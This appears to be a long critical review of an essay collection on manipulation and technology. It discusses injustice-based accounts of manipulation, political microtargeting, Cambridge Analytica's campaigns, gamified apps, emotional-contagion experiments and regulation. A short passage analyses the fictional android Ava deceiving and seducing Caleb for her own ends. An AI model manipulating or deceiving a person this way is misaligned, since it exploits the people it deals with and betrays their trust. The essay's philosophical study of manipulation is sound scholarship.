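Enoch's subject is adaptive preferences, not manipulation. People form adaptive preferences by adjusting what they want to fit what they can get. The standard example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. For Enoch, the fox has adapted his preferences only if he would now turn the grapes down even if he could reach them. This excludes a fox who settles for other food but still thinks the grapes are sweet.

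Such preferences are often harmless, but some are disturbing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who, after years in an abusive marriage, thought of abuse as a normal part of a woman's life. Looking for inner conflict may not help, because a thoroughly oppressed person may wholeheartedly endorse her preferences. Looking at what she prefers doesn't settle the matter either. One of Enoch's examples is a woman who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. In a society that didn't expect this of women, someone might freely make the same choice out of love. Enoch concludes that the problem lies in how the preference arose. If conditions that violate a woman's rights have shaped what she wants, her preference is less than fully autonomous.

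Klenk takes from Enoch the idea that we can identify the problem only by morally judging the history of a preference. He extends this idea to beliefs, feelings and actions, and argues that Enoch has really been analysing manipulation. On Klenk's view, Vasanti was manipulated, whether or not she is autonomous.

Enoch would probably disagree. He remarks that it's not clear in what sense the deeply oppressed are necessarily manipulated. His own claim is also more modest. He treats injustice as one of several things that can make a preference less autonomous, and thinks autonomy comes in degrees, whereas Klenk defines being manipulated entirely in terms of injustice. Klenk is right that Vasanti's acceptance of her marriage doesn't excuse the abuse, but we can say that by calling her oppressed, and it is less clear what calling her manipulated adds.

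*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) raises two objections to Enoch that also bear on Klenk. Pettigrew imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. The man can't defeat homophobia alone, so he reluctantly joins an activist group. Over time he comes to value working with others for its own sake, and would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression gave him this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call his choices nonautonomous. Klenk doesn't have to call them nonautonomous either, but he does seem committed to saying that the man's love of collective action is manipulated, which is at least as strange.

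The other objection is that the criterion may be circular. In Pettigrew's example, a society offers women roles that involve caring for others and offers men roles that reward self-interest, and both grow up wanting what they are offered. Whether this society is unjust depends partly on whether something is wrong with those preferences, but by Enoch's criterion that depends in turn on whether the society is unjust. Klenk can avoid the circle when he can point to a right that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as Vasanti's right not to be harmed. There may be no such right in subtler cases, including many that involve technology.

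### Why people disagree about manipulation

Klenk's most ambitious argument starts from philosophers' disagreement, described in chapter 2, about what makes something manipulation. He reports that other people disagree about it too. In an experiment, Klenk, Sunny Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock gave participants short descriptions of standard cases, including Othello's, and asked whether the person in each case was "deceived", "harmed", "played" or "unconsciously influenced", four options drawn from the philosophical debate. The participants regarded the cases as manipulation but disagreed significantly about what condition made them so.

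The chapter gives no figures and lists the study as under review in 2021. The study does not appear to have been published since. The study's title gives a different finding, that people see online influences as more manipulative than similar offline ones.

Klenk argues from this disagreement by reductio. If being manipulated depends on a single condition other than injustice, such as deception, then everyone who names harm or unconscious influence is wrong, and a great many beliefs about manipulation are false. Klenk finds this implausible, because humans evolved to be fairly good at recognising cheating, and manipulation is a way of cheating. But if people who mention deception or harm are picking up on an injustice, their judgements make sense.

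But the argument also works against Klenk's own injustice condition. If injustice is the true condition, people who think the condition is deception are still mistaken. Klenk avoids this result only by reinterpreting their answers as responses to injustice, and his rivals can do the same. Noggle could say that people who mention deception or being played are noticing that someone tried to lead Othello astray. The experiment can't settle which reinterpretation is right, because injustice wasn't one of the four options. The answers may not conflict anyway, since Iago deceived Othello, harmed him and played him.

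The evolutionary step is also doubtful. Someone can be good at spotting cheats without being able to say what cheating is, just as most people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Klenk considers a version of this objection and replies that it would be puzzling if people could apply the concept without any insight into it. He adds that calling an influence deceptive has different implications from saying that it undermines autonomy, so there would have been some evolutionary pressure to get the conditions right. That pressure may explain why people can tell deception from other wrongs, but not why they would know which of those wrongs defines manipulation.

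One could also deny that there is a single condition, in which case nobody has to be wrong. Klenk rejects this mainly because a single explanation is simpler. He later also gave a practical reason in Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*. He argues that if some forms of manipulation have nothing in common, laws that ban and punish it face a problem.

### Low bridges and false beliefs

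To bring in technology, Klenk needs injustices that nobody is committing. He finds them in the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, the wrong of treating people unfairly as knowers. One kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts prevents a group from making sense of its own experience. In the 1970s, for example, women who suffered sexual harassment found it hard to describe what was happening to them, partly because women had too little power to shape the common vocabulary. People may have helped create the gap, but it can explain what a woman believes or does even if nobody is maintaining it.

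Klenk argues that objects can similarly contribute to injustice through their affordances. An affordance is what a thing makes easier or more likely for a given user in a given setting. A gun, for example, makes it more likely that a heated argument will end in a death. It has this effect without having a mind, and other mindless objects can likewise make it harder for people to get what they are entitled to.

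Klenk's simplest example is a set of low underpasses on the way to a public beach. Everyone in the city is entitled to use the beach, but buses can't fit through the underpasses, so people without cars can't get there. Klenk concludes that the architecture manipulates them. The example comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that the New York planner Robert Moses had deliberately built low bridges over the parkways on Long Island to keep poor and Black people away from Jones Beach.

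Klenk doesn't mention that historians dispute this story. Winner took it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on one of Moses's engineers. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it "counterfactual", arguing that the parkways excluded commercial traffic anyway and that Black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by other routes. The planning historian Thomas Campanella also doubted the story and compared the bridges with those on three other parkways of the period. His figures, reproduced in Braverman's *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (2017), show that clearance averaged 2.73 metres on Moses's parkway and 2.94 to 3.13 metres on the others. Campanella concluded that the engineer had probably told the truth. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) still describes the story as subject to debate.

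Moses's intentions don't matter to Klenk's argument, since Klenk wants an example of injustice that needs no agent. But it does matter whether the bridges kept anyone away. If the rules already excluded buses, they explain why people stayed at home, and the height of the bridges adds very little to that explanation.

Even if the story is true, it isn't obviously an example of manipulation. A woman whose bus won't fit under the bridge to the beach still wants to swim, and may know why she can't. A locked gate would have the same effect. The bridges exclude her unjustly, but they needn't influence what she thinks or wants.

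Coercion raises the same problem. The gunman violates his victim's rights, and that violation explains why she hands over her wallet, so by Klenk's definition her behaviour is manipulated. Klenk doesn't seem to want this result, because elsewhere in the chapter he contrasts manipulation with "other forms of influence like coercion". Yet in a note he gives another example of behaviour explained by injustice, in which someone feels threatened and gives in to illegitimate demands. The injustice account therefore doesn't solve the demarcation problem.

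Enoch separates conditions that change only a person's options from conditions that change what she prefers. It might help Klenk to say that an injustice manipulates people only when it changes what they prefer. The gunman would then be a coercer, since his victim preferred her life to her wallet all along. The bridges would merely exclude the woman who still wants to swim, but they might manipulate her neighbour, who has decided that she never liked the beach. However, Klenk could no longer count the man who sulks to get his partner's attention as a manipulator, if all he does is make ignoring him more unpleasant.

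Klenk's other example fits this revised account better, because it concerns a belief. A recommender system leads someone to increasingly extreme videos, and he comes to believe that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged. Klenk supposes that people are entitled to the truth. The system makes false beliefs more likely, so it contributes to a violation of that entitlement, and this injustice may explain the man's belief.

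Klenk states the entitlement too strongly, though. If people were simply entitled to the truth, a conscientious teacher who passed on an error from a textbook would violate her pupils' entitlement, and they would be manipulated. A narrower entitlement would be more plausible, perhaps one against having falsehoods promoted because they hold our attention. But then we would have to ask why the system recommends the videos, as Pepp and colleagues do in chapter 5. Klenk accepts that his account needs a theory of justice and much more evidence about how particular technologies affect people.

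It isn't clear that the argument from Fricker helps with Ava either. The gap in women's vocabulary was unjust because of how a whole society had distributed power, and one android deceiving one man is nothing like that. Klenk says that Caleb has a right "to be shielded from seduction" and that Ava violated it even if she has no intentions, but most adults don't think they have such a right. Klenk's earlier suggestion, that Ava used Caleb as a mere means to her ends, describes the wrong much better, but it assumes that she has ends.

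### Chess, flirting and consent

Klenk discusses several cases that look like manipulation without injustice. In one, suggested by the philosopher Nathan Wildman, Iago and Othello are playing chess. Iago makes a series of moves that suggest an attack on one side of the board, Othello strengthens his defences there, and Iago attacks on the other side and wins. Some people would call this manipulation, though Iago has done nothing wrong. Klenk replies that the rules of chess don't require players to care about each other's reasons, so there was no injustice, and Othello was "fooled" or "duped" but not manipulated.

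By contrast, Klenk is willing to accept that behaviour is manipulated when it results from someone flirting to make another person desire them, or from a researcher manipulating a consenting volunteer in a psychological experiment. If it is manipulated, he says, there was an injustice, though perhaps a trivial one that was permissible all things considered. He generalises that whenever we are prepared to call behaviour manipulated, we will find some injustice, "however minor".

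Given both replies, it is hard to see what could count against the account. If a case involves no injustice, Klenk can deny that it is manipulation, and if we insist that it is, he can look for a smaller injustice. The account is still falsifiable in principle, because we could use an independent theory of rights to determine in advance which cases involve an injustice. But Klenk doesn't offer one, and he seems to decide whether there was an injustice by first deciding whether there was manipulation.

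If the volunteer knowingly agreed to be manipulated, she has no complaint against the researcher, since consent normally makes permissible what would otherwise violate someone's rights. This counts against replying that the researcher commits a minor injustice, outweighed by the value of the experiment. Klenk thinks that a chess player who accepts the rules suffers no injustice, so he would need to explain why agreeing to an experiment is different. If he treats the two cases alike, he has to deny that a volunteer can consent to being manipulated.

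If people can be manipulated without a manipulator, there may also be nobody to blame. Klenk concedes that some questions about blame may have no satisfactory answer. But we can still ask whether those who design and deploy a technology are to blame, just as we can ask this about a soldier's superiors whether or not the soldier is responsible. He also thinks that the ethics of technology should concentrate on preventing future harm. This is a reasonable answer for the bridges, since a highway authority can be obliged to raise them even if everyone who built them is dead. It is less helpful for deciding who has to act when a false belief spreads across several platforms.

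Other philosophers have written little about the account. Delft University's research portal records nine citations for *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, against 38 for Klenk's 2021 article on manipulation as carelessness. Klenk has mostly returned to defining manipulation by what the manipulator does. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, makes indifference the unifying condition instead of injustice. If indifference is understood in terms of functions, this definition doesn't require anyone with intentions either, which was a large part of the injustice account's appeal. But it also applies when the influence fails. Ava's behaviour would have been equally indifferent if Caleb had seen through her and gone home, so the definition doesn't explain what it is for Caleb to have been manipulated.

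## Targeted political adverts, games and news feeds: what makes online manipulation wrong

Political microtargeting uses personal data to send individual voters tailored messages. For instance, a party might infer from a woman's posts that she worries a lot and show her an advert about crime. Many people blamed the practice for the Brexit vote and for Donald Trump's election in 2016, but nobody knows how much it contributed to either.

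In *Microtargeting people as a mere means*, the book's eighth chapter, Jongepier and Wieland look for an objection to microtargeting that doesn't depend on whether the adverts work. Most critics worry about the consequences for voters and democracy, and would have little to object to if the adverts turned out to change hardly any votes. Jongepier and Wieland share that worry, but they also want to judge the people who send the adverts. They quote a colleague who didn't much mind which shoes personalised adverts led them to: "it's their indifferent attitude towards me that bothers me".

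### Do the adverts work?

Jongepier and Wieland rely on two experiments from Zarouali and colleagues' *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting* (2022). An algorithm used participants' writing to estimate how extraverted they were. In the first experiment, Dutch participants saw an invented advert for a left-wing green party. The version for extraverts used confident, commanding language, and it improved extraverts' opinion of the party more than the version that didn't match their personality. In the second, the advert was for a right-wing liberal party. Introverts responded more to fear ("the safety of our country is at stake") and extraverts to enthusiasm ("our country is safer than ever").

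Both experiments compared matching adverts with mismatched ones, so the difference might arise because the wrong advert puts people off. A party deciding whether to pay for data needs to know whether tailored adverts work better than one good advert for everybody. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared tailored and general appeals for charity. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than general ones, but correctly tailored appeals raised more than general ones in only one of two studies.

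Research on political chatbots shows why the comparison matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy, but it no longer looked effective when a fourth experiment added a control group that received unpersonalised answers. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with about 77,000 participants. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), they found that tailoring arguments to people's demographics or existing opinions had a small effect compared with using a larger model, training it differently or telling it to use another rhetorical strategy.

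Some results are more favourable to tailoring. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic information about them, but also cites large studies which found that tailoring added little to strong general prompts. In an experiment with 368 people, reported in *Is Personality Key?*, Decker and Krämer (2023) varied the style of a political message and whether it agreed with the reader's existing views. They concluded that matching a message to personality alone may not be the most effective approach.

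On present evidence, a personalised political message is usually not much more effective than a good general one. This weakens objections to microtargeting that appeal to its consequences, so more depends on whether Jongepier and Wieland's alternative works.

### Frank and the firm that doesn't care

Their alternative comes from Kant, who thought it wrong to use people merely as means. Using people is often harmless, as when someone gets a friend to help paint a wall. Kant's example of using someone *merely* as a means is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he doesn't intend to.

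It is hard to say what distinguishes using someone merely as a means from using them as a means. Secrecy isn't necessary, because people forced into a vaccine trial may know exactly what is happening to them. Ignoring someone's protests isn't necessary either, because the lender doesn't protest. Jongepier and Wieland argue that even a lack of consent isn't necessary, using an example adapted from the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld. A firm called Oxbridge Analytica profiles people's moral principles in order to get a fascist elected. One user, Frank, thinks it over carefully and consents because he supports the cause, but the firm neither knows nor cares. Jongepier and Wieland think the firm still used Frank as a mere means, just as it used everyone else.

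Jongepier and Wieland therefore adopt Kleingeld's test, which depends on the attitude of the person using someone instead of the response of the person being used. You use someone as a mere means if you don't make your use of them conditional on their genuine consent. Kleingeld adds that you must make it conditional as a matter of moral principle. Jongepier and Wieland relax this requirement, and allow a party to worry about fines and its reputation too, provided that moral reasons also count.

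The verdict about Frank is open to question. Suppose a man has told a friend to help herself to his books, and she takes one without caring that she has his permission. She shows contempt for him, but she hasn't stolen the book. Arguably, Oxbridge Analytica similarly has a vicious attitude to Frank but hasn't wronged him. Jongepier and Wieland need the claim that it has wronged him, because they want to show that microtargeters act wrongly and not just that they are unpleasant.

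Jongepier and Wieland also argue that caring about consent takes more than the right state of mind. A firm might sincerely resolve to stop if people objected, and then forget to ask them. So they list eleven ways of failing to care, including not noticing a person, not checking that she has understood, pressuring her and tricking her. The list doesn't apply everywhere. Lost hikers may follow a stranger down a mountain without asking if she obviously wouldn't mind, though two men following a woman shouldn't assume this. Jongepier and Wieland think that firms assume consent far too easily online, and that a click on a cookie banner proves very little.

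Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture When Roads Are Paved with Bad Intentions*, make a similar complaint about commercial designers. They argue that these designers may be indifferent to whether customers govern their own choices, even when a shop's aims happen to match its customers'.

### Consent to what?

A party that microtargets a voter uses her data, her attention and, if it succeeds, her vote. Jongepier and Wieland think the consent that matters is consent to giving the party her vote. They find it odd to ask people whether they would like to be manipulated, and they expect that an advert with a warning attached would probably stop working. That expectation now looks doubtful. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports experiments in which adverts matched to how open people were to new experiences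 kept some of their persuasive advantage despite warnings. If warnings leave much of the effect intact, a party could ask a voter's permission to target her and still persuade her.

Choosing the vote as the thing the party uses also creates a problem, because Jongepier and Wieland wanted an objection that holds even when the adverts fail. If a voter ignores the advert and votes for someone else, the party hasn't used her vote. They could reply that the party *tried* to use her as a mere means, and that trying is wrong too. Or they could say that it used her attention and her data, but then its attitude to her consent to those uses should matter, and they had set those uses aside.

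Jongepier and Wieland themselves raise the worry that their account is circular. They argue that microtargeting is wrong because the party doesn't care about genuine consent. But consent isn't genuine if it results from manipulation, and microtargeting was the example of manipulation they set out to explain. They reply that their list explains what not caring is, so the wrong lies in the lack of care and not in the manipulation. This works only if each item on the list can be understood without the concept of manipulation. The item that matters most for microtargeting is tricking someone into being used, and several philosophers think manipulation is tricking people. Jongepier and Wieland avoid the circle by explaining tricking as misleading, but their case against microtargeting then depends on whether the adverts mislead.

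### Alice, Bob and an honest advert

Some targeted adverts plainly mislead. If a party tells introverts that the country is in danger and extraverts that it has never been safer, it misleads at least one of the groups. Jongepier and Wieland's other example, taken from Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, is subtler. A politician's data suggest that Alice dislikes immigrants, so he tells her that he will curb immigration. He tells Bob, who seems more progressive, that he will fight discrimination against immigrants at work. He tells unemployed people that he will raise monthly benefits, and people who want lower taxes that he will stop benefits after a year.

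He could keep all four promises, so he needn't have lied to anyone. Jongepier and Wieland call this the chameleon effect, and say that he misleads each voter about his priorities. Bob, who can't see Alice's advert, takes him for a friend of immigrants. This seems right, although canvassers have always chosen what to mention on each doorstep. Targeting makes such selection cheaper and harder for journalists and opponents to notice.

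Suppose that a party with a published manifesto finds out who cycles to work and sends them an accurate advert about its plans for cycle lanes. It doesn't describe its priorities differently to anyone else. Nobody has tricked the cyclists, and the advert may help them decide. Jongepier and Wieland accept that microtargeting of this kind is possible, and that it could even express respect for people as citizens. They mention that it might reach people who take no interest in politics. However, *From informed to overwhelmed* (Zarouali and Schreurs, 2026) found no significant association between changes in a person's exposure to such adverts and changes in that person's interest or involvement.

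They could still object to the cycling advert if the party would have lied to win more votes. But then the same advert would be wrong from one party and acceptable from another, and voters can't tell which they have received. Klenk's negligence account had the same difficulty with the honest shop assistant. So the argument gives a good reason to object to misleading adverts and cynical parties, but a weaker one for the general ban on microtargeting that Jongepier and Wieland think may be justified. Their case for the ban rests partly on the empirical claim that parties are very unlikely to target people respectfully.

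They admit they disagree with each other about a deeper objection. Asking for consent can itself be wrong, as when someone asks the first woman who walks into a meeting to make the coffee. Perhaps some ways of treating voters are wrong regardless of consent. The difficulty is then to say what makes them wrong without appealing to what people would agree to.

The European Union has since made consent a legal condition for using personal data to target online political adverts. Under Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, anyone targeting adverts this way must have collected the data from the voter herself, and she must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from anything else she agreed to. Even with her consent, the regulation forbids profiling based on especially sensitive data, including political opinions, religion and ethnic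 origin. That rules out the profiles of Alice and Bob. Extraversion isn't listed as sensitive, so a party could still tailor its tone to extraverts who had agreed.

The law thus protects consent to the use of data, whereas Jongepier and Wieland set that aside and focus on consent to giving one's vote. The law also can't require parties to care about consent. A party that obeys the rule only to avoid a fine acts legally, but by Kleingeld's test it still uses voters as mere means.

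### An election in Trinidad and Tobago

In chapter 18, Adam Pham, Alan Rubel and Clinton Castro argue that a campaign can be wrong because of its effect on an election, even if it has very little effect on any single voter. Their main case is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago. A pensioner there had folded his arms and refused to let the prime minister cross his property, and a protest movement called "Do So!" adopted the gesture. Cambridge Analytica, working for the party that most Indo-Caribbean voters supported, spread the movement with graffiti that seemed to come from young people. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, later explained in a sales presentation that the firm encouraged all young people not to vote because it expected young Indo-Caribbeans to obey their parents and vote anyway. He claimed that this produced a gap in youth turnout of about 40% and swung the election by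 about 6%.

A young man who stayed at home may have been sincerely fed up with politics, and might still stand by his decision. Pham, Rubel and Castro therefore doubt that the campaign took away his autonomy. Adapting Klenk's idea of carelessness, they argue that it manipulated young voters *as a group*, because the firm wanted the group to abstain and didn't care whether the group had reason to. They call this emergent manipulation, and say it makes an election less legitimate because the result no longer reflects what citizens jointly want. They add that legitimate government also needs institutions people can trust. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation with state support, attacked that trust by posing as American activists of every persuasion. Its posts reached 126 million people on Facebook, though most of those people were probably affected very little.

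This explains why an elderly supporter of the losing party has a complaint about the election, even though she never saw the graffiti and nobody used her as a means. Jongepier and Wieland's argument leaves her complaint out. But her complaint depends on what the campaign achieved. Nix had a reputation for exaggerating, and Aleksandr Kogan, the academic who gathered Facebook data, said, "What Cambridge has tried to sell is magic". If the graffiti didn't stop anyone from voting, the result was as legitimate as it would have been without it.

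Some of the features that Pham, Rubel and Castro use to describe emergent manipulation also fit ordinary campaigning. A party that puts a leaflet through every door approaches many people, hopes to sway a few, and says things they are already inclined to believe. The "Do So!" campaign differs because the firm hid behind somebody else's movement and didn't care whether abstaining served the people it encouraged to abstain. Both features would also be objectionable in a campaign aimed at one person.

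### Likes, streaks and moods

Social media can also influence people by changing what they are trying to achieve. In chapter 10, Gorin calls the likes and follower counts on Twitter (now X) sources of "game reasons", reasons that exist only because someone invented a scoring system. People normally have other reasons to say things, such as that they are true or that a friend needs to hear them. Gorin thinks adding points is always manipulative, because the points work independently of those reasons. He also calls it domination. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will. Gorin extends this idea to influence, which he calls arbitrary when no effective rule makes the influencer follow the other person's own reasons. By this standard, giving recovering alcoholics coins for staying sober is also domination,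 though Gorin thinks it is usually permissible. Domination in this sense therefore isn't enough to make an influence wrong, and Gorin admits that he doesn't yet know its moral significance.

Marianna Capasso's chapter applies the republican idea of freedom to digital nudges. W. Jared Parmer considers how games affect the rest of a person's life. He discusses Duolingo, a language app that rewards users for practising on consecutive days. He argues that a design that makes people reason in ways that serve its makers' hidden purposes typically hinders them in making their lives more meaningful. Nyholm (2022), in *Technological Manipulation and Threats to Meaning in Life*, argues more broadly that technological manipulation threatens the values people associate with a meaningful life, including those found in relationships and work.

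Other contributors consider the influence on people's feelings. In Facebook's 2012 experiment with users' feeds, people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer themselves, and the same was true of negative posts. Nathan Wildman, Natascha Rietdijk and Alfred Archer say that such experiments put users in a state of "affective powerlessness", in which others control their emotions and they have little or no control in return. Lovers also affect each other's moods, but neither is powerless in this sense. Users can leave Facebook, but the three philosophers reply that people can be powerless in one part of their lives, and that by one estimate social media take up nearly two and a half hours of an average user's day. They probably overstate how much control Facebook had, since, as Alexander Fischer notes in the next chapter, the effects were not especially strong. But their complaint that the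 influence was one-sided doesn't require strong effects. Facebook chose what hundreds of thousands of people would see in order to change how they felt, and those people could do nothing comparable to Facebook. Geoff Keeling and Christopher Burr connect digital manipulation with the related value of mental integrity, which is roughly the protection of a person's mind against interference.

### Rules for defaults and for bad moments

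Regulators need a standard that is easier to check than indifference or domination. In chapter 19, Kalle Grill proposes regulating defaults, which are what happens if the user does nothing. Most people stick with a default, and those who don't must spend time and effort to avoid it. Grill would therefore set minimum standards for defaults while leaving people free to choose something worse.

He suggests four principles. Under the first, non-consumption, a streaming service would have to stop after one episode unless the viewer asked for another. A site should collect only the data it needs to work for that user, and make refusing no harder than necessary, for instance by offering a single button that rejects all tracking. Finally, the content a platform shows by default should be true, or at least not demonstrably false or contrary to expert consensus.

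An official could enforce the first three by looking at the product, without proving that anyone meant to manipulate. The principle of truth is much harder to apply, because a news feed selects from millions of posts. Expert consensus also changes, and a platform that followed it strictly would sometimes have to stop recommending people who later turned out to be right. The principle also wouldn't stop the politician who wrote to Alice and Bob, since he told them nothing false. The limit on collecting data would do more to stop him, because he couldn't have built their profiles unless they had chosen to share the information.

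In the book's last chapter, Jiahong Chen and Lucas Miotto focus on when a message arrives. They discuss real-time profiling, which means working out someone's present state and using it to influence what she does next. Their examples include a ride-hailing app that detects when a passenger is drunk or has a nearly flat battery, and could use this to push her towards a more expensive ride. They also imagine MoodX, a social media company that detects users' moods and advertises what people in that mood will buy.

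Chen and Miotto call this "psychological hijacking". The company uses the user's state of mind to carry out a plan for its own benefit, as if her intentions mattered less than its own. It needn't deceive her or bypass her reason. For example, in another of their cases, a search engine company that wants to polarise voters shows people strong evidence for their preferred candidate just when they are calm enough to weigh it properly. Chen and Miotto add that real-time profiling is a "gateway wrong". Once MoodX can use a bad mood to make a sale, it can exploit the same mood in other ways, so it has put its users at risk without a good reason.

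The description is too broad, because a street trader who brings out umbrellas when it rains also profits from people's passing states. Chen and Miotto could say that the trader leaves his customers' standing intact, since they can see what he is doing and want to stay dry anyway. But then whether MoodX acts wrongly depends on its regard for the person it has caught at a bad moment, not on its timing. Jongepier and Wieland ask political parties for something close to this regard.

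Chen and Miotto are more persuasive about the law. European consumer law judges whether a practice would distort the choices of an *average* consumer, a test that is hard to apply when a company tailors its offer to one person at one moment. Data protection law gives special protection to health data and political opinions, but not to the fact that someone's battery is flat. In 2022, they also criticised the draft AI Act, which banned manipulative systems only if they caused physical or psychological harm. The final Act's test of significant harm is broader, but an inflated fare home would rarely meet it.
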